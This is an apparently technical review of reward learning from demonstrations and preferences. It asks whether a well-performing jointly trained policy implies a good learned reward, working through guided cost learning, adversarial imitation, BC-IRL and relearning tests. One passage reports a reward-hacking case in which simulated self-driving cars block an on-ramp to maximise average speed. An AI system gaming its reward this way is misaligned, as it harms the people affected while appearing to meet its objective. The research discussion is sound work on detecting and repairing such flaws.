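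The times count only the robot's movement. When Levine and colleagues trained policies with similar software, a task took about ten minutes, but the robot moved for only three or four. The rest went to computation and to returning everything to its starting position. At that ratio, the two pouring runs would have taken roughly 15 to 36 minutes each, and someone also had to put the almonds back. Levine and colleagues needed only 20 to 25 attempts per task with their hand-written cost. Their tasks were different and involved no camera, but the figure suggests that a cost that transferred well could save much of the practice at each new position. Finn and colleagues excluded the attempts spent training new policies from their counts, so their results can't confirm this.

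### How much weight the pouring result can bear

Finn and colleagues refer to the most challenging "tasks", but they report a gap between relearning the cost and reusing it only for pouring. They used their three simulated tasks to compare guided cost learning with earlier methods, and each time they tested the robot in the condition where it had practised. They report no simulated results for a learned cost that was frozen and reused in another condition.

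The pouring figures are averages over two cup positions and, according to the table's caption, the success rates are averages over ten attempts. There are no error bars, and no indication that anyone repeated the training at either position. If there were ten pours in all, 84.7% corresponds to 127 almonds out of 150 and 34% to 51. The sample is effectively smaller than 150, because almonds in the same pour tend to land or miss together. A score of 34% could mean that a few pours were perfect and the rest missed, or that every pour lost about two thirds of its almonds.

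The averages also don't show how much success varied between positions. If both positions count equally, the jointly trained policies must have reached at least 69% at the worse one, because the other cannot exceed 100%. The policies trained on the learned cost could have scored 34% at both positions, or 68% at one and 0% at the other. Those would be different problems, because in the second case the reused cost would have worked fairly well at one position and failed completely at the other.

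The gap is wide enough that Finn and colleagues' policies probably did differ. The cause is much harder to identify because the comparison changed several things at once. The jointly trained policies started from the demonstrations. In their discussion, Finn and colleagues describe the learned costs as hard to optimise again "from scratch", but they don't specify how the new policies began or how many attempts each had. A worse starting point or fewer attempts could explain part of the gap, even with the same cost function in both cases.

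It is also unclear which cost the new policies were trained on. Finn and colleagues say that the learned cost succeeded less often "on new positions", but not how they paired the positions where they learned a cost with those where they reused it. The table gives one set of attempts for both columns, so the cost behind the 34% apparently came from the same joint training as the 84.7%. If so, that cost had already been fitted with attempts at a position nobody demonstrated, and 34% is the success rate of new policies trained on it afterwards. Testing the hypothesis would require training a fresh policy on each of two costs, one fitted with attempts at the new position and one fitted without them. No condition in the experiment isolates the effect of those attempts on the cost.

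The results of the two tasks fit the coverage argument in one respect. Reuse worked perfectly when the inputs were relative to the target, and poorly when the cost function had to infer the target's position from camera images. But pouring was also harder in other ways, and its demonstrations did not obviously lack variety in cup position, the only thing known to have changed. If people spread the thirty demonstrated positions evenly over the 28 by 13 centimetre rectangle, there was one every three or four centimetres. The cup was then never far from a demonstrated position during testing, if the test positions were also inside the rectangle. Finn and colleagues observe that the policy tends to succeed even when the cost is too local to be useful elsewhere, which is an alternative explanation for the gap.

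A referee for ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, noted that the researchers offered some intuition for why the policy could still be useful when the cost failed. The referee asked for the "scientific justification" and whether similar results would appear on other problems. The published version still gives only an intuitive explanation and results from one task.

For future work, Finn and colleagues suggested training policies on a succession of new instances and adding the attempts to the data each time, instead of discarding the cost after each instance. This might eventually provide enough data to learn a cost that also holds in parts of the state space the robot has not yet visited.

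## If the robot succeeds after retraining, has the reward improved?

A robot may pour well after retraining for either of two reasons. The better-reward explanation, which Finn and colleagues hypothesised, is that practice at the new cup position gave the robot a more general cost function. The steering explanation is that the cost function was poor throughout, but frequent revisions to it still steered the policy towards pouring well.

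### How a poor reward can steer a policy well

The hand that moves along a line from 0 to 20 shows how steering can happen. The demonstrations stop at the target, 14, and the robot's first attempts stop at 4. Suppose the cost function can only fall steadily to the right, fall steadily to the left, or stay flat. In each round, the robot refits it by comparing the demonstrations with its latest attempts, then moves its stopping point by at most one unit.

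The demonstrations lie to the right of the attempts, so the fitted cost falls to the right and the hand moves to 5. This repeats each round until, after ten rounds, the hand stops at 14. The attempts now match the demonstrations, so the next fitted cost is flat. The policy is perfect, but all ten sloping costs have their minimum at 20, so a new policy trained on any one of them would overshoot the target by six units. A new policy trained on the final, flat cost would learn nothing.

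The hand succeeds because refitting would reverse the slope if the hand went past 14, and because the limit on each step keeps it from reaching 20 before the next refit. Guided cost learning has both the refitting and the step limit. On the real robot, it also started the policy from the demonstrations, so the policy may never have entered the regions where the cost was most wrong.

A reward that keeps changing during training can also guide the policy badly. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes some of the instability of adversarial imitation to the classifier's shifting boundary, which gives the policy a different reward from one round to the next. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) raises a similar objection to alternating reward and policy updates in general, and proposes training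 each once, in sequence. A changing reward therefore doesn't guarantee success, but when a jointly trained policy does succeed, the guidance it got from the changing reward could be the reason.

The relearning test helps to tell the explanations apart by training a new policy on the frozen reward in the same place. If the reward has become good, the new policy should do about as well as the jointly trained one, given enough practice. If revisions to the reward steered the jointly trained policy to success, the new policy may do much worse. In the pouring task, the jointly trained policy reached 84.7% and the new one 34%. This looks more like steering, although differences in starting point or practice may explain part of the gap.

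Finn and colleagues write that the pouring policy succeeded at the test positions "although the learned cost functions for this task were worse". They say the cost was local because of how the samples were chosen. They add that one can still learn from demonstrations by "retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function", and describe the method as actually learning a policy, using the knowledge that the demonstrations are near-optimal under some unknown cost.

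These remarks seem to conflict with the hypothesis that practice on a new instance produces a better cost function. Both could be true if "better" only means better near the path the robot ended up taking. Both could also be true if the cost function improved from useless to mediocre and the revisions accounted for the rest of the policy's success. But then that success is weak evidence about the reward, since the policy could have succeeded whether or not the reward had improved.

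### What remains of an adversarial classifier

In adversarial imitation, a perfect policy can leave behind an empty reward, and the reason is a short calculation. Consider one action in one state. The demonstrator chooses it with probability p and the robot with probability q, and the classifier outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon's classifier estimates the probability that it came from the robot, which is 1 − D.) With equal amounts of data from both, the classifier's average loss on this action is proportional to

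−p log D − q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best output is D = p/(p + q). If the robot chooses every action exactly as often as the demonstrator does, then q = p and D is 1/2 everywhere.

Suppose that, at some point in the pour, the demonstrator has a 90% chance of waiting until the cup is over the target and a 10% chance of tipping it too early. The table shows the classifier's best output as the robot improves.

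| How often the robot tips early | D for tipping early | D for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The policy's reward rises with D. At first, waiting earns a much higher reward than tipping early. The difference shrinks as the robot improves and vanishes when the robot matches the demonstrator. In the last row, the robot is better than the demonstrator, and tipping early now earns the higher reward. This makes sense as a correction to this robot's behaviour, because it brings the robot back to 10%. But it would be a very bad reward for training a new policy, because a policy that maximised it would always spill.

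The formula is undefined in places that neither the demonstrator nor the robot visits, because p and q are both zero. The output there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. An initially clumsy new policy could spend much of its early training in such places.

A classifier with a special structure can avoid the collapse. Fu and colleagues built one for their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or AIRL. In its simplest form it is

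D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

where f is a learned function of the state and action, and the robot's own probability q is filled in rather than learned. When D reaches 1/2, exp(f) must equal q, which by then equals the demonstrator's probability. So f ends up as the logarithm of that probability: −0.11 for waiting and −2.30 for tipping early. The output of the classifier is the same everywhere, but the reward inside it still distinguishes the two actions. This is the log-probability reward again, though, which only restates the demonstrator's policy. Fu and colleagues found several cases where it simply encouraged imitation of the demonstrator after a change in the environment had made that the wrong thing to do.

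Guided cost learning should not collapse in this way either. Finn and colleagues show in their paper on adversarial networks that when the classifier contains the maximum entropy cost, the best cost doesn't depend on the robot's policy. With enough data, the learned cost would come to explain the demonstrations, however well the robot was doing. So the collapse to 1/2 cannot explain the pouring result. A better candidate is that the cost was local because it was learned from a small number of attempts.

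The collapse is also incomplete in practice, probably because the policy never matches the demonstrator exactly. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) evaluated reward learning on Arctic shipping routes. New policies trained with a frozen classifier from Ho and Ermon's method reached unseen destinations in about 62% of attempts, compared with 9% for a policy that moved at random.

### Scoring a reward by the policy it trains

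If the maximum entropy loss only requires the demonstrations to score better than the robot's attempts, one remedy is to ask more of the reward. In *BC-IRL*, Szot and colleagues judge a reward by whether training on it makes a policy behave more like the demonstrator. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy makes attempts and takes one training step to increase its reward under the current reward function.
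2. The method compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states, and computes the average squared difference.
3. It works backwards through the training step to find how a small change in the reward function would have reduced that difference, and changes the reward accordingly.

The name comes from the second step, which uses the behaviour cloning loss. Here that loss trains only the reward, and the policy still learns from the reward by trial and error.

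The hand example shows why this might help. Suppose the robot aims at 4, the demonstrator stops at 14, and one training step moves the aim by half the slope of the reward at the current position. If the reward is flat around 4, the aim stays there and the squared difference is 100. If the reward rises with a slope of 2, the aim moves to 5 and the squared difference falls to 81. Minimising this loss therefore favours a reward that rises towards the target where the robot is practising. The maximum entropy loss was nearly minimised by a reward that was flat there, as long as it was lower than at the demonstrations.

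Szot and colleagues first tried this on a point that moves on a plane. The goal is at the centre, each attempt lasts five steps, and there are four demonstrations, one from each corner. Their method learned a reward shaped like a bowl, with its best point near the goal. Maximum entropy methods instead learned an X, with high reward along the four demonstrated paths and low reward everywhere else.

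They then froze each reward and trained new policies on it, from the original starting areas and from new ones that did not overlap with them. The new policies trained for five million steps, as many as the reward learning had used. The table gives the final distance to the goal (squared, by the paper's formula), averaged over three runs. It includes *f-IRL* (2020), a method that adjusts the reward so that the robot visits each part of the state space about as often as the demonstrator does. "Exact maximum entropy" computes Z by dividing the plane into small cells and doesn't train a policy alongside the reward.

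| Method | Jointly trained policy | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Guided cost learning had the best jointly trained policy and the worst reward. Its reward was the only one in the table that couldn't be used to retrain a successful policy even from the original starting areas, so unfamiliar starts can't be the reason it failed. Anyone who looked only at the first column would have picked that reward. This is a very clear case of a good policy with a bad reward, although this version of guided cost learning used a different policy-training algorithm from the 2016 robot's, and the people who ran it were proposing a competing method.

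f-IRL fails at a later stage. Its reward retrained a policy from the familiar starts almost perfectly but did badly from the new ones. This agrees with the results in *f-IRL* itself, where rewards learned from a single demonstration trained new policies to nearly the expert's level on the original tasks. Passing the relearning test in one instance doesn't establish that a reward will work in another.

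The failures from new starts were partly due to too little training. After 15 million steps instead of five million, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward ended 0.08 from the goal, nearly as close as it had from the familiar starts. The arms of the X all meet at the goal, so the reward was highest in about the right place, but it was slow to learn from because a policy had to wander for a long time to find that place. On a physical robot, the difference between a slow reward and a wrong one may not matter much, because at the pouring robot's 20 actions a second, 15 million steps would take almost nine days of continuous movement. Szot and colleagues don't report a longer run for guided cost learning, so its reward could have been slow to learn from too, or had a worse problem.

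In a harder version of the task, with an obstacle between the starting area and the goal, BC-IRL also did worse in relearning than in joint training. Its jointly trained policy ended at 0.08, while new policies trained on its reward ended at 0.62 from the same starts and 0.79 from new ones, with large variation between runs. Slow learning may again explain the gap, since the joint training had 15 million steps and the new policies had only five million. Still, even a method designed to produce rewards that can train policies can look better in joint training than in the relearning test.

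### Whether the reward is worth more than the policy

The researchers used a simulated robot arm to compare reusing the finished policy in a new setting with freezing the reward and training a new policy on it there. The arm had to bring its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target. The targets lay in a cube with 20-centimetre sides in the 100 demonstrations, and in larger cubes in the tests. The percentages are success rates.

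| Side of the test cube | AIRL: new policy on the reward | AIRL: old policy | BC-IRL: new policy on the reward | BC-IRL: old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 96% | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| 40 cm | 94% | 57% | 100% | 70% |
| 55 cm | 34% | 38% | 76% | 48% |

In the 40-centimetre cube, AIRL's reward clearly generalised better than its policy, so joint training had produced a useful reward as well as a policy. In the largest cube, the reward no longer had that advantage. (Another table in the paper gives 38% instead of 34% for the new policies, which doesn't change the conclusion.) BC-IRL's reward was still useful in the largest cube, even though the demonstrated targets covered only about 5% of the cube's volume.

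More demonstrations from the small cube made little difference. In the largest cube, policies trained with AIRL's reward succeeded 42% of the time when the reward was learned from five demonstrations and 38% when it was learned from 100. For BC-IRL, the rates were 69% and 76%. We would expect this if the missing information was about places the demonstrations never covered.

One result doesn't fit either explanation well. The researchers also carried over both the policy and the reward, and kept training the old policy on the frozen reward it had originally been learned with. In one test, with targets from just outside the demonstrated region, AIRL's old policy succeeded in 74% of attempts before this further training and 5% after it. A new policy trained on the same reward reached 98%. Szot and colleagues don't explain the drop. The training procedure seems a likelier cause than a fault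 in the reward, so a single failed retraining doesn't prove that a reward is bad.

### When more practice makes the reward worse

McKinney and colleagues found that, in one of their tasks, better jointly trained policies came with worse rewards, so success in joint training need not mean that the reward is good. They learned rewards from preferences, not demonstrations. A simulated judge used a hidden true reward to compare pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour. As in guided cost learning, the behaviour came from the policy being trained, and training alternated between the policy and the reward.

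The task was to make a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, move forward quickly. The researchers varied how long the jointly trained policy practiced, from one million to eight million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more practice, the jointly trained policy earned more true reward, but new policies trained on the frozen reward earned less. They ran reward learning ten times for each amount of practice and trained five new policies per run, so this is much better evidence than two cup positions.

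The mix of clips used in the comparisons may explain why. With eight million steps, the policy was already running well when it supplied most of the clips, so nearly all of them showed good running. With one million, the clips ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a policy starting from scratch, which has to progress from flailing to running. They did not test this by changing the mix of clips directly.

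The same could happen to a robot learning from demonstrations. As its policy improves, its new attempts look more like the demonstrations, so they provide less information about how the reward should rank bad attempts. Guided cost learning keeps the attempts from earlier rounds, which should help, but a robot that starts from the average demonstration may never have made the clumsy attempts that a new policy would begin with.

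Another of their experiments rules out slow learning as the cause. A wall with a narrow gap divided a grid of 20 by 20 cells, and the true reward favoured staying in one half, the "inside". The jointly trained policy mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside, and the learned reward sometimes wrongly gave outside cells a very high score. The researchers computed the best policy for the learned reward instead of training a new one by trial and error, so a failure could not come from too little practice. Some of these policies did much better than the jointly trained one, but almost as many did much worse, with a true reward close to zero, because searching more thoroughly for reward led them to the wrongly scored cells.

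Averaging five separately trained reward networks largely solved the problem. The networks make different errors outside the data, so their average has fewer extreme scores. Every new policy then did at least as well as the corresponding jointly trained one. Averaging hardly affected the jointly trained policies, so testing only those would have missed its benefit.

In a smaller grid, more practice did not cause this harm. New policies did slightly better than the jointly trained ones, even though the measured distance between the learned and true rewards eventually grew. McKinney and colleagues warn that their fixes may not work on larger problems.

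### Rewards that survived relearning

Joint training does sometimes produce a good reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a hand-written reward with a serious flaw. In a traffic simulation, for instance, the reward was the average speed of the vehicles, and the self-driving cars trained on it blocked an on-ramp so that nobody could merge. The method learns a correction from preferences between the current policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, retrains the policy on the corrected reward, and repeats.

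Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked for the relearning failures by freezing the repaired rewards and training new policies from different random starting points in simulations of traffic control, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. In all three, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. When training continued for longer than it had during the repair, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. It eventually deteriorated in the insulin task, and the researchers advise training new policies for about as long as policies were trained during the repair.

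That advice is sensible, but it means that the insulin reward was reliable only for policies that did not optimise it too hard. The method also has an advantage over a robot with only demonstrations, because its written reward gives some guidance even where there is no data. The method tries to leave that reward unchanged where it agrees with the preferences. When the researchers replaced the written reward with a random network in a small gardening task, the method no longer found near-optimal behaviour.

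A robot that fails after retraining also doesn't necessarily have a bad reward. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, the policy that one method trained jointly with its reward reached unseen destinations in only 4% of attempts, which is worse than moving at random. New policies trained on the same reward, now frozen, reached them in 59%. For the method that best explained the demonstrated routes, new policies trained on its reward succeeded in 35% of attempts on average, with wide variation between runs. Neither a good fit to the demonstrations nor a good jointly trained policy is a reliable substitute for training a new policy on the reward and testing it.

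### When a good policy is enough

Whether the cost function has improved may not matter for a robot that always pours into a cup in the same holder, because the policy works and the cost function won't be used again. It may also not matter for a robot that moves between a few fixed stations, if it is practical to retrain the robot once at each station and store the policies.

The arrangement fails when the policy has to change. With a worn gripper or a heavier cup, the robot may need more practice, and then it needs a reward that can still guide it. Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated robot whose policy, trained by adversarial imitation, had worked almost perfectly. After the change, that policy didn't move the robot forward at all and scored −59, while a policy trained on the true reward for the damaged body scored 316. The task was still possible, but the old policy gave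 the robot no way to learn how to do it with the damaged body.

A poor reward is also a problem for anyone who wants to train a larger policy network with it, use it with a stronger training algorithm, or infer the demonstrator's goal from it. If the cup can stand anywhere and the cost function is thrown away each time, the robot must repeat joint training at every new position, with the demonstrations as its only lasting source of information about the task.

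## What can attempts at a new instance teach when nobody demonstrates it?

A robot that repeats joint training at each new cup position collects many unscored attempts. Finn and colleagues hypothesised that these attempts help the cost function pick out what makes the task succeed. The example of the hand moving along a line shows how this could work and how further attempts could undo the improvement.

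### A useful miss

Every demonstration has the target at 10, so the learner can't tell whether to put the weight on distance from the target (w_r) or on distance from position 10 (w_a = 1 − w_r). Someone then moves the target to 14 and lets the robot practise there. Its first policy copies the demonstrations, so the hand stops at 10 and misses. That attempt costs 16w_r, while the demonstrations cost nothing under any weights. If the attempt and one demonstration count equally in Z, then

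loss = log(1 + exp(−16w_r)) + constant

This is lowest at w_r = 1, the correct cost. The miss provided the contrast that the demonstrations lacked, and nobody had to demonstrate the task at 14 or tell the robot that it had missed.

A policy trained on this cost stops at 14, right on the target. The next round of fitting treats that success as one more background sample, with a cost of 16w_a:

loss = log(1 + exp(−16w_r) + exp(−16w_a)) + constant

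Fitting now has to assign a high cost to both attempts. The best compromise is an equal split, which gives each attempt a cost of 8 and puts the best stopping point at 12. So refitting after the robot succeeded made the cost function wrong, although it had been right after the earlier failure.

### One Z or one for each instance

The effect of more attempts depends on how the method computes Z. Ziebart and colleagues learned from the trips of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, treating trips to different destinations as slightly different problems with a common reward. Each trip's likelihood compares it only with other routes to the same destination. In this version, a target position without a demonstration adds no term to the loss, so any number of attempts at position 14 would leave the weights unchanged.

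The loss that Finn and colleagues published instead has a single logarithm of a single average over all the background samples. The robot's attempts come from the new position, and the method adds demonstrations from the old ones, so the average mixes instances. Suppose the hand's background samples cover every stopping point and the two target positions count equally. The target at 10 then contributes √π to Z, and the target at 14 contributes √π · exp(−16w_r w_a). The demonstrations cost nothing, which leaves

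loss = log(1 + exp(−16w_r w_a)) + ½ log π

The table compares the two versions and omits terms that are the same for all weights. The last column gives the penalty from adding one demonstration at 14, which is the 16w_a² from the earlier calculation.

| Cost function | Where the hand stops | Shared Z, no demonstration at 14 | Separate Z, no demonstration at 14 | Separate Z, one demonstration at 14 |
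|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on position 10 | 10 | 0.693 | 0 | 16 |
| Equal split | 12 | 0.018 | 0 | 4 |
| All weight on the target (correct) | 14 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

With a shared Z, the fit moves to the equal split from either side. This reduces the error of a wholly wrong cost function from 4 units to 2, but raises the error of a correct one from 0 to 2. The fit settles at the equal split because the two terms conflict most there, so even the best stop costs 4 when the target is at 14. Sharing Z amounts to assuming that the demonstrator chose where the target stands as well as where to stop. Under that assumption, the lack of demonstrations at 14 counts as evidence that 14 is a bad place for a target.

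With separate likelihoods, one demonstration at 14 sets w_a to 0, and the hand stops on the target. Even with a shared Z, one demonstration at 14 among thirty would move the best stop to about 13.1, if both positions still count equally in Z.

This constructed example leaves out several things that affect a real fit. Finn and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in the cost, and a fit that stops early may never reach the minimum of the loss. Their neural network also shared its features across cup positions, so demonstrations a few centimetres away would have kept the cost of a good pour low at the new position. The example therefore can't predict what happened to the pouring robot, but it shows that attempts at a new instance can improve or damage a cost function, depending on where it started.

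### When success counts as failure

Fitting also raises the cost of successful attempts in a demonstrated instance, but there the demonstrations lower the cost of the same behaviour. The two effects balance when good behaviour is as common under the model as it is in the demonstrations. In an instance without demonstrations, only what the cost function carries over from other instances can lower that cost.

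Classifiers in adversarial imitation have a similar problem. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. They argue that once the robot behaves like the demonstrator, the classifier can separate the two only by irrelevant details. They therefore cut the robot's attempts short so that the training data rarely included its successes. This helped in lifting, stacking and putting a cube into a box, and it worked best when the true task reward determined when to stop. In the hand example, leaving out the successful stop at 14 would also have preserved the correct cost. But a robot at a new cup position usually has no true reward for choosing which attempts to leave out.

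Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, proposed keeping all the attempts but no longer calling them failures. Their method treats demonstrations as known successes and the robot's attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If η is the share of successes in the mixture, and "loss" means the classifier's average penalty when the correct answer is "failure", then

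(1 − η) × (loss on failures) = (loss on all attempts) − η × (loss on successes)

Nobody knows which attempts succeeded, so the method uses the loss on demonstrations in place of the loss on successes. Suppose half the attempts are successes, and the classifier gives successes and demonstrations a 90% chance of being successes and failures a 10% chance. Labeling a success or a demonstration as a failure gives a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30, while labeling a failure as a failure gives a loss of 0.11. If all attempts are labeled as failures, their average loss is 1.20, almost all of it from the successes. Ordinary adversarial training would reduce this average by giving good attempts worse scores. The method instead subtracts half of the demonstrations' 2.30 loss, because half the attempts are successes, which leaves the 0.05 that comes from real failures.

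A network that memorises the demonstrations can make the subtracted term so large that the result is negative, which is impossible for a true loss. Xu and Denil therefore limit how low the result can go, using a method from earlier work on classification.

They tested this in simulation with a robot arm that had to lift a toy banana or stack one cube on another. With the correction, the robot learned to lift almost as well as the expert, and it stacked much better than with the ordinary classifier. They also tested each classifier on demonstrations kept out of training. As the robot improved at lifting, the ordinary classifier accepted fewer and fewer of these, while still accepting all the demonstrations it had trained on. The corrected classifier accepted both the held-out and the training demonstrations throughout, and both classifiers rejected held-out failures. This is direct evidence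 that treating attempts as failures can cause overfitting, and that the correction can reduce it.

Xu and Denil trained the policies jointly with the reward, so these results don't show whether a new policy could learn from the finished reward. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing this in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, where they finished the reward before training a policy on recorded data. Each of their four simulated arm tasks had 8,000 recorded attempts, about a quarter of them successful. They used a small part of the successes as demonstrations and left all the other attempts unlabelled. In a sliding task, the policy scored 214 with the correction and 173 without it, compared with 312 for a policy trained on the true reward. When they gave every demonstrated state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, as a completely overfitted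 reward would, the policy scored 58. In a banana-stacking task, the scores were 257 with the correction, 232 without it, 300 with the true reward and 208 with the overfitted one.

*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) objects that the correction still treats every demonstration as equally worth imitating, including clumsy ones.

### Which attempts were the successes?

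The method also requires choosing η. Xu and Denil kept it fixed and got their best lifting results at 0.5. Setting it too low made the classifier reject even good demonstrations, and setting it too high made it accept failures. The true value of η should rise as the robot improves, but they left tracking it to future work.

Even the right η wouldn't determine the cost function in the hand example. Suppose the robot has made two attempts with the target at 14, one stopping at 10 and the other at 14, and someone tells it that half its attempts succeed. With all the weight on the target, the stop at 14 has a cost of 0 and the stop at 10 has a cost of 16. With all the weight on position 10, the costs are reversed. Both cost functions fit the demonstrations and mark half the attempts as good, so the corrected loss is the same for both. Xu and Denil acknowledge that, under their objective, the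 classifier's built-in tendencies determine which attempts count as successes.

The subtraction assumes that successful attempts look like the demonstrations, which is also less likely to hold on a new instance. A good pour at a new position may look different from any demonstrated pour. Xu and Denil tested one mismatch by changing the shapes of irrelevant objects between the demonstrations and the robot's practice. The corrected classifier again did better than the ordinary one. But the change didn't affect how to lift the banana, so the test didn't require the classifier to infer what success looked like in the new setting.

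*A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) uses a more cautious procedure. One classifier picks out data that is safely non-expert, and a second trains against only that data. But identifying safely non-expert data is still the difficult part when the target has moved.

In the hand example, one reliable label would be enough. If someone marks the stop at 10 as a failure, fitting that label pushes w_r up, with no matching push on w_a. *DrS* trains its classifier on successes and failures instead of demonstrations and attempts, and *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns the probability of eventual success from attempts labeled at the end as successes or failures. Both use information that a robot with only demonstrations doesn't have.

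### When the cost function can recognise a new instance

So far, the hand's cost function could make the new instance expensive only by changing its two weights. A more flexible one could simply add a charge b whenever the target is not at 10. With the shared Z, the loss becomes

loss = log(1 + exp(−b − 16w_r w_a)) + ½ log π

If b is 10, the logarithm is below 0.0001 for every choice of weights. The attempts at 14 then have almost no influence on the weights, so the learned cost barely changes, whether or not it was correct. The charge itself doesn't help the policy either, because it is the same wherever the hand stops.

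Żołna, Reed and colleagues found a classifier that did something similar. Their robot learned from 100 demonstrations to lift a red cube. The version that cut attempts short scored about 165 out of 200, but only about 30 after the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The classifier had memorised the block positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it could tell when an arrangement hadn't been demonstrated, whatever the robot did. The robot did much better when its practice attempts started from demonstrated arrangements.

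They also found a remedy that worked with new arrangements. Nothing relevant to the task happens in the first ten frames of an attempt, so they trained the classifier to be unable to tell the robot from the demonstrator in those frames. The robot then scored about 180 with the extra blocks present. The classifier could still use the red cube's position, which a general limit on its capacity might have obscured.

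The cue can also come from how people recorded the demonstrations. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this for legged robots that imitate human motion. Fitting a person's movements to a robot's body can produce feet that slide or sink into the floor, and a classifier can recognise the reference motion by these faults. *PDM* therefore trains a second policy to follow the reference motion in simulation, and uses that policy's movements as the examples to imitate. The classifier's scores for the two policies then converged instead of staying far apart from early in training. For pouring, the equivalent would be to have the robot replay the demonstrations with nobody holding its arm. This would remove the person from the images, but they would still show that the cup stood somewhere new.

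This may help explain why the learned cost transferred in dish placing but not in pouring, although Finn and colleagues didn't test it. The dish cost's inputs were relative to the slot, so a good attempt at the tenth slot looked much like a demonstration at one of the other nine, and little in those inputs marked the slot as new. The pouring cost used absolute positions and camera features, so it could have been high for every attempt at the new cup position without distinguishing a pour from a spill. But the two tasks also differed in other ways that could account for the result.

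### A direct test in simulation

Later in 2016, in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues ran guided cost learning on instances without demonstrations. They first trained a policy in a narrow range of settings where it could observe the true reward, and used recordings of its behaviour there as demonstrations. The robot then practised in a wider range of settings without observing the true reward, while the method refitted a learned reward with a single shared Z.

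For comparison, they fitted another reward directly to the true scores from the narrow range, froze it, and used it to train a policy in the wider range. The table gives success rates over a range of conditions that includes both the old and new settings.

| Task and what changed | Policy from the old settings | New policy on the frozen reward | Joint training in new settings | True reward in new settings |
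|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around an obstacle: its height | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with an arm: the arm's mass | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Reaching with a camera: target position | 69% | below 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Jumping over a wall: its height | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

Joint training beat the old policy in all four tasks, so unscored practice in new settings can be useful. In three of them, the reward's inputs did not include the obstacle's height, the arm's mass or the wall's height. This made it harder for the reward to distinguish new settings from old ones and penalise everything in the new ones, much as in the dish task. The camera task is more encouraging for pouring, because the reward network's input included an image of the new target position and the robot still reached it 92% of the time.

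It is less clear that the reward itself had become more accurate. In the first two tasks, joint training did better than training on the true reward, even though no learned reward can be more accurate than the true one. The researchers attribute the better results to the learned reward being easier to learn from. They also describe the repeated comparison between the current policy and the demonstrations as "a form of shaping or curriculum", which is close to the steering explanation.

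The comparison with the frozen reward can't isolate the effect of attempts from the new settings either. That reward never used those attempts, but it was also fitted to scores instead of demonstrations.

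## Does practising on many instances give a reward that transfers?

The experiments of Finn, Yu and colleagues showed that unscored practice in new settings can improve a policy, but did not establish whether the reward had improved too. Later studies varied the instances more widely, and a few also used a finished reward to train new policies with objects the robot had never handled. Varied practice was a poor predictor of whether a reward would transfer, and the information given to the reward mattered much more.

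### Practice in a single layout

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) measured what happens without varied practice. They built eight tasks in which a small robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat simulated world. The ten demonstrations of each task start from the same layout, and the robot practises only in that layout. The researchers then scored the trained policy in other layouts, from 0 for doing nothing to 1 for a perfect result.

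GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, averaged 0.72 in the demonstrated layout and 0.69 when everything started slightly out of place. When the robot and the blocks started in random places, GAIL scored 0.22, and behaviour cloning fell from 0.64 to 0.14. In one task, the robot drove along much the same arc wherever it started.

Training GAIL's classifier on randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of the images helped a little. Without them, GAIL scored only 0.09 in random layouts. Training on all eight tasks together lowered its score to 0.37 in the demonstrated layouts and 0.16 in random ones, possibly because the policy used colour to tell the tasks apart. The extra data still included only one layout of each task.

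These scores come from policies that could not practise in the new layouts. The obvious remedy is to change the layout for each practice attempt.

### Varied practice with few demonstrations

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, tried this in nine simulated tasks. In seven of them, such as opening a drawer or locking a door, the positions of the object, the table and the arm all varied. The other two, a maze with a random starting point and block stacking with randomly placed blocks, varied less. The robot had 2 to 25 demonstrations of the task it was learning and 200 of each of several other tasks, which it could not practise.

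The table gives the average success rate over the nine tasks for MPG, the paper's method, and for four of the nine methods the paper compares it with.

| Method | Reward during practice | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| DVD | Frozen before practice began | 14.6% |
| Multi-task AIRL | Updated | 26.1% |
| GAIL | Updated | 35.9% |
| Best behaviour cloning | No reward and no practice | 40.7% |
| MPG | Updated | 81.2% |

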